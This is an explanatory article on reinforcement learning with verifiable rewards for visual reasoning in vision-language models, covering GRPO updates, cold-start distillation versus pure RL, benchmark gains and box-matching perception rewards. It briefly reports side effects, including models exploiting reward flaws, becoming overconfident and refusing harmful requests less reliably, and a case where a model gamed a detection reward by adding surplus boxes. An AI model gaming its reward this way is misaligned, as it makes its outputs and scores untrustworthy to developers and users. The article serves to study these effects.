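# Reinforcement learning for visual reasoning in multimodal models and its side effects

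## How verifiable-reward training works on questions about images

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. It writes answers to questions about images such as photographs, charts and geometry diagrams, and many current models first write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. Since early 2025, developers have used reinforcement learning to train these models to reason about images. The model makes several attempts at a question, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring rule is usually a program that compares the final answer with a known correct one.

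Models trained this way score higher on tests of visual mathematics, science and spatial reasoning, but researchers have also found side effects. Some models improve even when the training images are missing. Others rely less on the image as their reasoning grows longer, or describe it incorrectly but still answer correctly. In other experiments, researchers reported that models exploited flaws in the reward, became overconfident, lost unrelated skills or refused harmful requests less reliably. Several of these effects are easier to understand with a knowledge of what the scoring program checks and how its score changes the model.

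### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, these are a vision encoder, a small connecting network (the "merger") and a large language model (Qwen team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a feature vector, which is a list of numbers, for each. In Qwen2.5-VL, the generation before Qwen3-VL, the patches are 14 pixels wide, according to *Better Supervised Fine-tuning for VQA* (2025), so a picture of 336 by 336 pixels yields 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The merger then compresses each block of four neighbouring features into one visual token, a vector of the same size as those the language model uses for pieces of words. This leaves 144 visual tokens for the picture. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an architecture without this compression,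 in which a single 336-pixel view takes up all 576 tokens.

The visual tokens and the question's tokens enter the language model as one sequence, which is why *Counting Circuits* (2026) likens the vision encoder to a tokenizer for images. The model then writes one token at a time, as any language model does, based on the image, the question and everything it has written so far. Qwen3-VL also feeds visual features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

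The encoder normally processes the image only once, before the model starts writing. The visual tokens stay available throughout, but whatever the model notes about the image along the way becomes text. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey of the field, *Reinforced MLLM*, that recent work has concentrated on text-only chains of thought. Once such a chain contains the sentence "the third bar reaches 40", later steps can build on that sentence without going back to the bar, even if the sentence is false.

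### What the program checks

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on text-only models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the established method at the time, scored responses with a reward model, a separate network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a function that checks whether the answer is correct.

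Verifiable-reward training on questions about images differs from the text version only in that the input contains an image. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the training data as triples of an image, a question and a correct answer. The model receives the image and the question and writes a response. The reward is 1 if the answer in the response is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise, and training maximizes the average reward.

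To make the comparison, the program has to find the answer in the response. In the set-up described in *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), the model writes its reasoning between a pair of markers and puts the final answer in a box. Many developers add a small reward for following the format. The Qwen team instead specifies the format in the prompt, and it penalizes responses that are in a different language from the question.

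Researchers also write and select questions so that programs can check the answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for text models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite competition problems so that every answer was an integer, because programs parse integers reliably. Every question that Wang and colleagues generate for *HopChain* also has a number as its answer. The Qwen3-VL team gathered about 30,000 queries in mathematics, coding, logic, visual puzzles and localization (marking an object's position in the image with a box or a point), all with solutions that rules or executed code can check.

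This kind of reward is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. A process reward instead scores individual steps of the reasoning. Reinforcement learning often follows a cold start, which is supervised training on written-out reasoning.

### One update, step by step

The most common algorithm for turning rewards into changes in the model's parameters is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO removes that network and instead uses the average score of several responses to the same question as the estimate.

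An update begins with the model sampling a group of G responses to one image and question. The responses differ because the model chooses tokens with some randomness. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and *DAPO* used 16. In a group of five, if the program finds the first two answers correct and the other three wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

The algorithm then converts each reward r into an advantage A, which measures how much better a response did than its group:

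A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If two of five responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other three earn 0, the mean reward is 0.4. The standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 5, or about 0.49. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about +1.22, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about −0.82. The five advantages sum to zero, so the update pushes some responses up only by pushing others down. Giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0, as in *DAPO*, produces the same advantages because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel out the change.

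Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare correct answer change the model more than a common one, regardless of why the answer was correct. When only one response out of five is correct, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 and that response gets an advantage of +2.0.

Next comes the change to the model itself. For every token in every response, the algorithm computes a ratio ρ: the token's probability under the model as it is being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. The quantity to maximize is

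min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds the ratio between two limits and ε is often 0.2. When the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability increases this quantity until ρ reaches 1.2, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. When the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops paying at 0.8. GRPO averages the result over the tokens of each response and then over the group. The limits matter only when the algorithm makes several updates from one batch of responses, since at the first update every ratio equals 1. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, *DAPO* 16.

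Finally, GRPO penalizes drift by subtracting a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* weighted this penalty by 0.04. *DAPO* dropped it, arguing that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, and *HopChain* also omits it. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective explicitly ties the model to its earlier behaviour on tasks outside the training set.

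### When a group produces no update

If all five responses are right, or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then affects the update only through the drift penalty, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes for text models. In that work, GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts and began to learn only after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000.

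How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the question. Let p be the pass rate, the chance that a single response is correct, and treat the responses as independent. All G are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For a hard question with p = 0.1 and a group of five, this is 0.41. Larger groups raise it, as the values below show.

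| Pass rate p | G = 5 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

*DRIFT* (2026) treats pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 as the useful middle range, since at least 83% of groups there are mixed. In practice, many groups are not mixed. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, trained two small text models with groups of eight and found that 46% and 53% of the groups were mixed on mathematics, and 37% and 43% on logic puzzles. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate that 44% of groups produce no update on a collection of 215,608 text problems, also with groups of eight. The formula also applies to images, but these percentages may not carry over to visual questions.

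Developers therefore select questions by difficulty. The Qwen3-VL team sampled 16 responses to each multimodal query from an early version of its largest model and discarded the query if all 16 were wrong. Before training each model in the family, the team also removed queries with a pass rate above 90%. The training set depends on what the model can already do, and questions about details that it never reads correctly tend to drop out.

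### Variants of the algorithm

Experiments on visual reasoning use several successors to GRPO. One of these, DAPO, discards groups of responses that are all right or all wrong and samples more questions until the batch is full. It raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before the incentive to raise it stopped, while a token at 0.9 had no effective limit, so unlikely continuations had little chance of becoming more likely. DAPO also weights every token in the batch equally, whereas GRPO weights every response equally. According to *HISPO* (2026), this change shifts influence towards longer responses. On a competition mathematics test, the full set of changes raised a text model's score from 30 to 50 points. Discarding uniform groups, the last change added, accounted for 8 of those 20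 points.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* that a few tokens with extreme ratios can otherwise destabilize training when the reasoning is long. It is less certain why GSPO works. A preliminary test in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) produced nearly the same learning curves with and without weighting by this ratio, which suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole responses. Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO), which the Qwen team used for Qwen3-VL, replaces the hard limits with a smooth function, so a token's influence fades as its ratio moves away from 1.

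These variants change which groups count and how far a single update can go. The reward remains one number for each response.

### One advantage for every token

In GRPO with an outcome reward, every token of a response receives the same advantage. *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as broadcasting the advantage across the response. A sentence describing the image, a line of arithmetic and the final answer all get +1.22, or all get −0.82.

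In an example from *HopChain*, a model already trained with RLVR was asked how many dots five ladybirds have together. It counted 2, 4, 3, 6 and 7 dots and answered 22. The true counts were 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6, which make 19. In training, this response would earn 0, and if some other responses in its group were correct, the update would make its two correct counts less likely along with the three wrong ones. If the model had instead counted one dot too many on one ladybird and one too few on another, its total would have been 19, and the update would have reinforced the two wrong counts as much as the three correct ones.

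Guessing has the same effect. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so by the formula above, 76% of its groups of five responses contain both right and wrong answers. Training continues to update the model, although the rewarded responses don't reflect a better reading of the image.

Averaging over many groups partly solves this problem. If reading the image correctly makes a right answer more likely, correct readings will appear in rewarded responses more often than misreadings, and training will favour them on balance. This fails when the answer does not depend on the reading, for instance because the wording of the question reveals it or because a familiar type of problem has a likely answer. In those cases, the reward does not push the model to describe the image accurately. Zhou and colleagues treat the difficulty as a case of credit assignment,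 the general problem in reinforcement learning of working out which actions led to a result.

Misreadings are common in models trained this way. Han and colleagues used a larger model to classify the errors of a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a visual mathematics test, and it classified 48.9% of them as perception errors. Wang and colleagues asked human annotators to sort 20 wrong responses from each of their benchmarks, and perception errors were again the largest group. Neither study's count includes a comparison with the model before training, so neither shows whether reinforcement learning made its perception better or worse.

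### The tests

Experiments on the effects of this training mainly use four kinds of tests. Visual mathematics tests contain problems with figures. MathVista mixes charts, diagrams and other images, MathVerse presents each problem in several versions that divide the information differently between text and diagram, and MathVision takes its problems from competitions. Spatial tests cover position, distance, direction or the arrangement of objects, sometimes across several views of a scene. General perception tests, such as MMBench, MMStar and RealWorldQA, cover the content of many kinds of images and usually require little calculation. Hallucination tests check whether a model's output contains claims that the image does not support, for instance through questions about an absent object.

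Visual mathematics tests usually check only the final answer, as the training reward does, so an answer reached by luck or through errors that cancel out counts as correct in both.

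## Distillation first or reinforcement learning alone, and the gains each brings

Developers train visual reasoning models in two main ways. Both usually begin with an instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to follow requests and answer questions. In pure reinforcement learning (RL), this model then learns only from its own attempts. The other method adds a cold start before RL, in which the model trains on written examples of reasoning. A stronger model usually writes these examples, and learning from another model's output is called distillation.

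Pure RL can reinforce a way of reasoning only after it appears in the model's own samples. A cold start can supply reasoning that the model would rarely produce by itself, but the model may copy the form of that reasoning without its substance. Many experiments on the question start from Qwen2.5-VL with 3 or 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B), so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much each stage adds.

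### Reinforcement learning alone

In *MM-Eureka*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 15,616 school mathematics problems with images, collected from Chinese textbooks and examination papers. They kept only problems with a fill-in answer, to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the required format earned another 0.5. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and the researchers dropped problems where all eight were right or all eight were wrong. In a run without this filter, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed almost to zero.

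Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-Rethinker*, trained the same base model on about 16,000 questions, most of them on mathematics and science with images and about 3,000 text only. The reward was 1 or 0 and depended only on the answer. One of their two additions to GRPO is a replay method that stores responses with a non-zero advantage and reuses them when too many new groups are all correct or all incorrect. This happens often. When they trained a 72B model, the share of examples with a non-zero advantage fell from about 40% to below 20% within 256 update steps.

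Their other addition, forced rethinking, applies to a fraction of the responses. After the model finishes one of these responses, the training program appends a phrase that prompts it to check its work, and the model continues from there. The researchers keep only the continuations that end in a correct answer and add a supervised loss that makes the model more likely to write similar text. VL-Rethinker is therefore not strictly pure RL, but none of the reasoning comes from a stronger model.

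| Test | MM-Eureka-7B: before → after | VL-Rethinker-7B: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.2 → 73.0 | 68.2 → 74.9 |
| MathVerse | 47.9 → 50.3 | 46.3 → 54.2 |
| MathVision | 25.4 → 26.9 | 25.1 → 32.3 |

Averaged over the three tests, MM-Eureka gained 2.9 points and VL-Rethinker gained 7.3. Most of the difference seems to come from VL-Rethinker's additions to GRPO. When Wang, Qu and colleagues trained on their own questions with plain GRPO, the average gain was also 2.9 points. Dropping uniform groups added 0.7 points, replay added 1.6 and forced rethinking added 2.0.

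The gains are less consistent in larger models. VL-Rethinker-72B improved by 5.6 to 6.8 points on each of the three tests. The 32B version of MM-Eureka gained 6.6 points on MathVerse but lost 5.7 on MathVision, where its base model scored 40.1.

Meng and colleagues also compared RL with imitation on identical problems. Their own test has 500 multiple-choice questions each in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and the 7B model averaged 53.5 on it before this training. Supervised training raised the average to 57.7, or to 57.1 when it used worked solutions, and RL raised it to 64.5. Although the training problems were all mathematical, RL added 10.8 points in physics and about as much in biology. The worked solutions came from textbooks, which tend to be terse and leave out false starts. The result is evidence against imitating those solutions, but it may not apply to a cold start,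 which normally uses much longer reasoning from a model.

### A cold start before reinforcement learning

In *Vision-R1* (2025), Huang and colleagues report that they struggled to make a multimodal model write complex, human-like reasoning with RL alone. They therefore gave the model a cold start, training it to imitate multimodal reasoning examples built without human annotators before applying RL. After the cold start, the model tended to overthink, so they added a training schedule called Progressive Thinking Suppression Training to correct this. Wang, Qu and colleagues similarly found that RL on visual questions rarely lengthened the reasoning or led to spontaneous self-correction, though it often does both in text models. They responded with forced rethinking instead of a cold start.

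*OpenMMReasoner* (2025) follows the same order and uses GSPO for RL. It found that a modest number of well-designed examples was enough for a good cold start, and that variety in subjects and reasoning traces mattered more than the number of examples.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) report scores for every training stage in *ReVisual-R1*, which shows how much RL contributed. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 283,000 written-out solutions to text problems, with no images. They then applied RL on about 26,000 multimodal questions, followed by RL on about 30,000 text questions. In most cases, the reward was 1 or 0 for the answer. Their six tests include MathVision, MathVista and the version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem into the image.

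| Stage | Average of six tests | MathVision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.4 | 26.6 | 68.2 |
| After the text-only cold start | 47.1 | 47.9 | 70.5 |
| After RL with images | 47.7 | 47.6 | 71.9 |
| After RL on text | 49.6 | 48.8 | 73.1 |

The cold start accounts for 12.7 of the 15.2 points gained, RL with images for 0.6 and RL on text for 1.9. The effect is especially large on MathVision, the competition test, where training on text alone added 21 points. This suggests that the base model was limited there more by its reasoning than by its visual perception.

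The effect of RL after this cold start also depended on the method and the order of the stages. With plain GRPO, the average fell from 47.1 to 45.1. Chen and colleagues attribute this to groups of responses that all received the same reward, and they reached 47.7 only with a method that discards responses with near-zero advantages and favours those with large ones. RL on text directly after the cold start lowered the average to 44.9, and RL with images then raised it only to 45.5. Little of ReVisual-R1's gain therefore came from RL, but the cold start also used about five times as many examples as both RL stages together.

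### How much of the gain belongs to each stage

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison. For each of two model sizes, it tests the same model with a cold start only, with RL only, with both, and with neither. The researchers took 50,000 questions on charts, science and geometry from existing collections. Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote the solutions for the cold start, and the researchers kept those with a correct answer. The RL stage used the same questions. The averages cover MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and We-Math, another visual mathematics test.

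| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 49.47 |
| Cold start only | 49.46 | 53.62 |
| RL only | 48.79 | 55.10 |
| Cold start, then RL | 50.84 | 55.66 |

RL's share of the gain depends on whether it is measured after a cold start or on its own. The 7B model gained 6.2 points from the full recipe, and 2.0 of them, about a third, came from RL after the cold start. Yet RL alone produced 5.6 points, or about 90% of the full gain. The model learns largely the same thing from both stages, so whichever comes first produces most of the gain. The same caution applies to ReVisual-R1, since Chen and colleagues did not report a score for RL alone.

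Adding the cold start to RL gains 2.05 points for the 3B model and 0.56 for the 7B model, which is a fairer measure of its value. The researchers conclude that the combination consistently beats either stage alone. This is true of the averages but not of every test. At 7B, RL alone scored higher than the combination by 0.7 points on MathVerse and by 0.1 on MathVista, where 0.1 points is one of the test's 1,000 questions.

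Scores from different studies are harder to compare. The untrained 7B model scores 66.3 on MathVista in this study and 68.2 in the others, and its MathVerse score ranges from 43.8 to 47.9. Scores for trained models also vary. The developers of VL-Rethinker-7B report a gain of 7.2 points on MathVision, but in the comparison by Chen and colleagues it scores 28.4, only 1.8 above the base model. Differences of one or two points between recipes from different papers therefore mean little.

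### What the model should imitate

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* casts doubt on treating phrases such as "re-evaluate" as a sign that visual models are learning to stop and correct themselves during RL. Some researchers had interpreted them this way after reports of such an "aha moment" in text models. Across 16 sampled responses to each MathVision question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B already used such phrases in 6.1% of responses before any RL. In MM-Eureka, which was trained with RL, the rate was 12.0%, but the responses containing the phrases were slightly less accurate than those from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 18.7% against 20.2%.

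This alone does not show that rechecking is useless, because a model may write "re-evaluate" mostly on hard questions, and those responses would then be less accurate even if the rechecking helped. A training experiment in the same study avoids this problem by comparing two cold starts, each using 10,000 correct responses from the 32B teacher. One set contained only responses with reflective phrases, and the other was a random sample. After RL, the model that had imitated the random sample scored higher. The gain from forced rethinking in VL-Rethinker suggests that rethinking can still help when the model practises it on its own mistakes, though counting reflective phrases is not a good way to detect that benefit.

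The same researchers tried several other kinds of cold start with the 3B model. The table gives the four-test average after each stage.

| Solutions for the cold start | After cold start | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 48.79 |
| From the 32B teacher | 49.46 | 50.84 |
| From a 7B teacher | 47.45 | 50.01 |
| Draft, self-criticism, final version | 45.87 | 49.54 |
| Image description, then solution | 46.31 | 48.94 |
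| Wrong attempt, "re-evaluate", correct attempt | 47.39 | 48.72 |
| Only solutions with a wrong answer | 45.22 | 48.26 |

Training on wrong solutions alone raised the score by 5.2 points, more than half the gain from correct solutions. The researchers infer that how well a cold start teaches the structure of step-by-step reasoning depends only partly on whether the steps lead to the right answer. After RL, the model trained on wrong solutions scored half a point lower than with RL alone, and the pasted-together "re-evaluate" examples gave no advantage either.

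Chen and colleagues tested whether the examples need images. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 40,000 examples sampled from two multimodal sets, including the one from *Vision-R1*, and two text-only mathematics sets. The text-only examples substantially improved performance on both visual and text tests, while the multimodal examples brought limited gains. To find out why, they gave 100 sampled problems to a stronger model. Its responses averaged 8,208 tokens on problems from DeepMath, a text set, and 821 tokens on those from *Vision-R1*. It solved 75% of the text problems and 96% of the visual ones.

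The visual problems were thus much easier, and their solutions were a tenth as long. The experiment changes difficulty, length and the presence of images at once, so it does not show that images are a poor basis for a cold start. Equally hard visual problems might have worked as well or better.

### Why the studies disagree

*SFT or RL?* (2025), which introduced the VLAA-Thinker models, argues against a cold start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because a model that has learned to imitate reasoning may be harder to improve with RL afterwards. To compare the two kinds of training, the researchers built one multimodal dataset with reasoning traces for both. They also give an example of a response that contains "re-evaluate" but still ends in a wrong answer. Defenders of the cold start agree that such wording doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

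The finished models rank differently on different tests, so their scores do not show whether distillation first or reinforcement learning alone works better. VLAA-Thinker-7B, whose final version was trained with GRPO, averages 51.7 in the four-test comparison above, behind MM-Eureka at 53.6. On the six tests of Chen and colleagues, VLAA-Thinker leads with 42.5 to MM-Eureka's 39.4.

Differences in the cold-start examples explain part of the disagreement. In the 3B experiments, the best cold start improved on pure RL by two points and the worst ended below it, so a study's recommendation may depend on the quality of its reasoning traces. The source of the traces may matter as well. According to Wang, Qu and colleagues, developers often have a text-only model write the reasoning from a verbal description of the image. The student then learns to imitate reasoning produced without access to the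 image itself. In the experiments that favoured a cold start, the teacher was a larger vision-language model from the same family, so its solutions were probably closer to what the student could have written.

The benefit of distilling first also depends on the base model. A cold start from the 32B teacher added only half a point to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was already capable enough for RL to find good solutions among its samples, but it added four times as much to the weaker 3B model. Difficulty is probably another factor, because long solutions to hard problems helped most on MathVision's competition questions, where short attempts tend to fail. None of the studies varies all of these conditions together, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

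### Spatial tasks and larger models

Most early experiments trained and tested models on mathematics, but work from 2026 also measures spatial reasoning. One such study, *HopChain*, comes from the Qwen team, which develops leading open models. It reports scores for two Qwen3.5 models after supervised training and again after RL. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. One uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters, and the other uses 17 billion of its 397 billion.

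The team ran RL once on mathematics problems alone and once with about 6,000 to 8,000 "multi-hop" questions added, in which each step depends on what the model found in the step before. One example asks the model to count a toy sheep's eyes, find a doll to its right, read a word on a paper in front of a second doll, and combine the counts. Qwen3-VL-235B wrote the questions, and the team kept a question only if four human annotators independently reached the same answer.

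| Test | Model | After supervised training | After RL on mathematics | After RL with multi-hop questions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 35B | 61.97 | 73.71 | 76.05 |
| MathVision | 397B | 77.38 | 81.68 | 83.71 |
| ERQA | 35B | 44.50 | 48.25 | 51.38 |
| ERQA | 397B | 53.75 | 60.50 | 60.00 |
| RealWorldQA | 35B | 75.42 | 78.17 | 79.35 |
| RealWorldQA | 397B | 79.87 | 79.87 | 81.70 |

ERQA tests the kind of spatial understanding a robot needs. RL on mathematics raised the ERQA score by 3.8 points in the smaller model and 6.8 in the larger one, so some of the improvement carries over to spatial questions. The multi-hop questions then added three points in the smaller model and nothing in the larger one. ERQA has only 400 questions, so a score near 50 has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and differences of this size could partly reflect chance.

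On MathVision at least, RL added far more here than it did after ReVisual-R1's cold start. The smaller model gained almost 12 points from RL on mathematics alone. The team used preliminary training data rather than the final Qwen3.5 recipe, so the released models may have gained more or less from their own RL stage.

The benefit of the added questions depended on their form. The team also trained the smaller model on shortened versions and compared averages over five tests, including MathVision, ERQA and RealWorldQA. The model averaged 63.7 before RL and 68.5 after RL on mathematics alone. Adding complete multi-hop questions gave 70.4, adding questions without their first half gave 66.7, and adding questions reduced to the last step gave 64.3. Both shortened versions therefore did worse than mathematics alone, and the single-step version barely improved on the model before RL.

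*Spatial-Zero* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to spatial reasoning without any existing images or questions. It used three copies of one model. The first proposes a scene and multiple-choice questions about it, the second writes a program that builds the scene in the 3D software Blender, and the third answers the questions from rendered views. A fixed program calculates the correct answers from the objects' positions and rejects questions that are ambiguous or about something hidden. The third copy earns the usual reward of 1 or 0. Training alternated among the copies for three rounds.

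| Model | Average of six spatial tests: before → after | MMSI-Bench: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.78 → 50.53 | 31.20 → 36.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.14 → 53.37 | 31.70 → 37.40 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.34 → 47.45 | 29.40 → 33.50 |

These gains of two to three points are smaller than VL-Rethinker's on mathematics, but they are averages over three random seeds, and all three models improved on all six tests. When the researchers trained only the answering copy of the 4B model and left the other two copies unchanged, the gain shrank from 2.8 to 1.1 points. Much of the benefit evidently came from questions that adapted to the model's weaknesses, not just from a steady supply of new scenes.

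Correct labels matter even more. Li and colleagues cite an experiment with SpatialEvo, a related system that also computes answers from 3D geometry. It scored 46.1 on a spatial test with those answers as labels, and 18.8 when the label was the most common answer among the model's own responses. If a model consistently misjudges distances, using its most common answer as the label rewards that mistake. Geometry provides a standard independent of the model, as an answer key does in mathematics.

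### New ability or likelier answers

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it more likely to produce answers that were already within its reach. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a question with pass rate p, the chance of at least one correct response in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

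Suppose that training raises the chance of solving a question in one attempt from 10% to 50%. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts was already 99.9% before training, so it can barely improve. If RL only makes existing answers more likely, the trained model should do much better with one attempt (k = 1), but its lead should vanish as the number of attempts, k, grows. A lead that persists at large k would suggest that the trained model can solve questions the original model could not solve at all.

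Meng and colleagues looked for this difference in a vision-language model. They sampled eight responses to each question on a mathematics test from Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from MM-Eureka-32B, the same model after RL. The RL-trained model was much more reliable on questions that the original model had answered correctly at least once, but the number of questions without any correct response hardly changed. The researchers conclude that RL helps a model apply knowledge it already has and adds little new knowledge. This is consistent with the training method, in which groups without a correct response produce no update.

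Eight failed attempts don't prove that a model can't answer a question. If its probability of answering correctly is p = 0.01, all eight attempts will fail 92% of the time. When only one of the eight is correct, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +2.6, so repeated training could in principle make the model answer the question reliably. This is amplification if any p above zero counts as an existing ability, but to a user who asks only once, the model has learned to solve a new problem.

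Pass@8 is also harder to interpret on multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing gets at least one of eight attempts right 90% of the time, so a high pass@8 is weak evidence of ability. A model that fails all eight times is probably repeating the same mistake rather than guessing, and RL would first have to break that pattern.

VL-Rethinker provides further evidence for amplification. Before training their model with forced rethinking, Wang, Qu and colleagues made it reconsider every answer at test time. Its scores rose on all benchmarks, so it could already correct some of its errors when prompted, although it also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. On MathVision the relative improvement was 2.5%, compared with 8.5% after training with forced rethinking, and the trained model reconsidered its answers on only some of the questions. The training apparently worked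 partly by teaching the model when to use a skill it already had.

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* reports a change in the model's internal representations. Effective rank, which measures roughly how many independent directions these representations use, rose from 73.6 to 90.7 on MathVision questions in the 7B model after both training stages. The researchers interpret this as added knowledge. However, the measure is indirect, and they applied it to the trained model only after both stages, so the increase may have come from the cold start.

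A cold start is more likely than reinforcement learning to teach the model something new, because its solutions come from outside the model. But the 3B model gained 5.2 points from imitating only wrong solutions, which are unlikely to have taught it many correct methods. Imitation, like reinforcement learning, therefore seems to work partly by drawing out what the model could already do. Testing this would require sampling hundreds of answers per question before and after each stage, on problems whose answers are hard to guess.

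## Rewards for finding, boxing and counting objects

In localization, counting and text reading, the answer itself describes the image, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem. A program can therefore score it directly by comparing the model's boxes, points or transcription with existing annotations. The score is a verifiable perception reward.

This kind of reward usually gives partial credit. A box that covers most of a dog earns more than one that covers only its tail, whereas a mathematics answer is either right or wrong. Many different outputs can be good enough, since moving a box by one pixel rarely matters. If the image contains several objects, the program must match predictions to objects before it can score them.

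Graded rewards matter for GRPO because groups with identical rewards produce no update. Suppose that five boxes for the same object earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. None is perfect, but the best one still gets an advantage of +1.83. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.92, 0.90, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.89 late in training produce the same advantages, so a trivial difference between boxes can affect the update as much as a large one.

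### Overlap between boxes

The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If the true box is 10 by 10 and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 2 units to the right, the overlap is 8 × 10 = 80 and the union is 100 + 100 − 80 = 120. The IoU is then 80/120, or 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.75. If the prediction is also 2 units too low, the overlap shrinks to 64 and the union grows to 136, so the IoU drops to 0.47 and fails both thresholds.

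### Pairing boxes with objects

In *Visual-RFT*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked the model for a list of boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A program matched these to the true boxes and set the IoU to 0 for any box without a good enough match. The reward combined the average IoU of the predicted boxes, a confidence term and a format term. The confidence term was the stated confidence c for a matched box and 1 − c for an unmatched one.

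The confidence term discourages high confidence in wrong boxes, but it does not train a model to state accurate probabilities. If a box has a 70% chance of matching and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c), which is highest at c = 1. Full confidence likewise maximizes the expected reward for any box that is more likely right than wrong.

The IoU term averages over predicted boxes, so a model can raise it by leaving out difficult objects. *VisionReasoner* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward that corrects this. It finds the best one-to-one pairing between N true boxes and K predicted ones with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems. Each pair with an IoU above 0.5 adds 1/max(N, K) to the reward. The table compares the IoU terms of the two rewards on an invented image with three dogs.

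| Model's output | Visual-RFT | VisionReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| One box, with an IoU of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Three boxes, with IoUs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| The same three boxes and three that miss | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Dividing by the larger of the two numbers penalizes both missing and surplus boxes. Surplus boxes are a known risk, since the model in VLM-R1 exploited a detection reward by adding them. But VisionReasoner's rule rewards an IoU of 0.6 as much as one of 0.9. Two similar terms partly compensate by rewarding box coordinates within 10 pixels of the true ones and centre points within 30 pixels.

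In *Perception-R1*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much these details matter. (A later paper uses the same name for a different model.) They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 10,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of photographs with boxes around everyday objects. They scored it by average precision (AP), which falls when a model misses objects or boxes things that are not there. Before this training, the model scored 16.1. Rewards for format and IoU raised the score to 18.8, and adding a reward for the right object class raised it to 20.2. Adding a reward for finding the right number of objects produced the largest gain, to 27.6, and adding a penalty for missed objects raised the score to 28.1.

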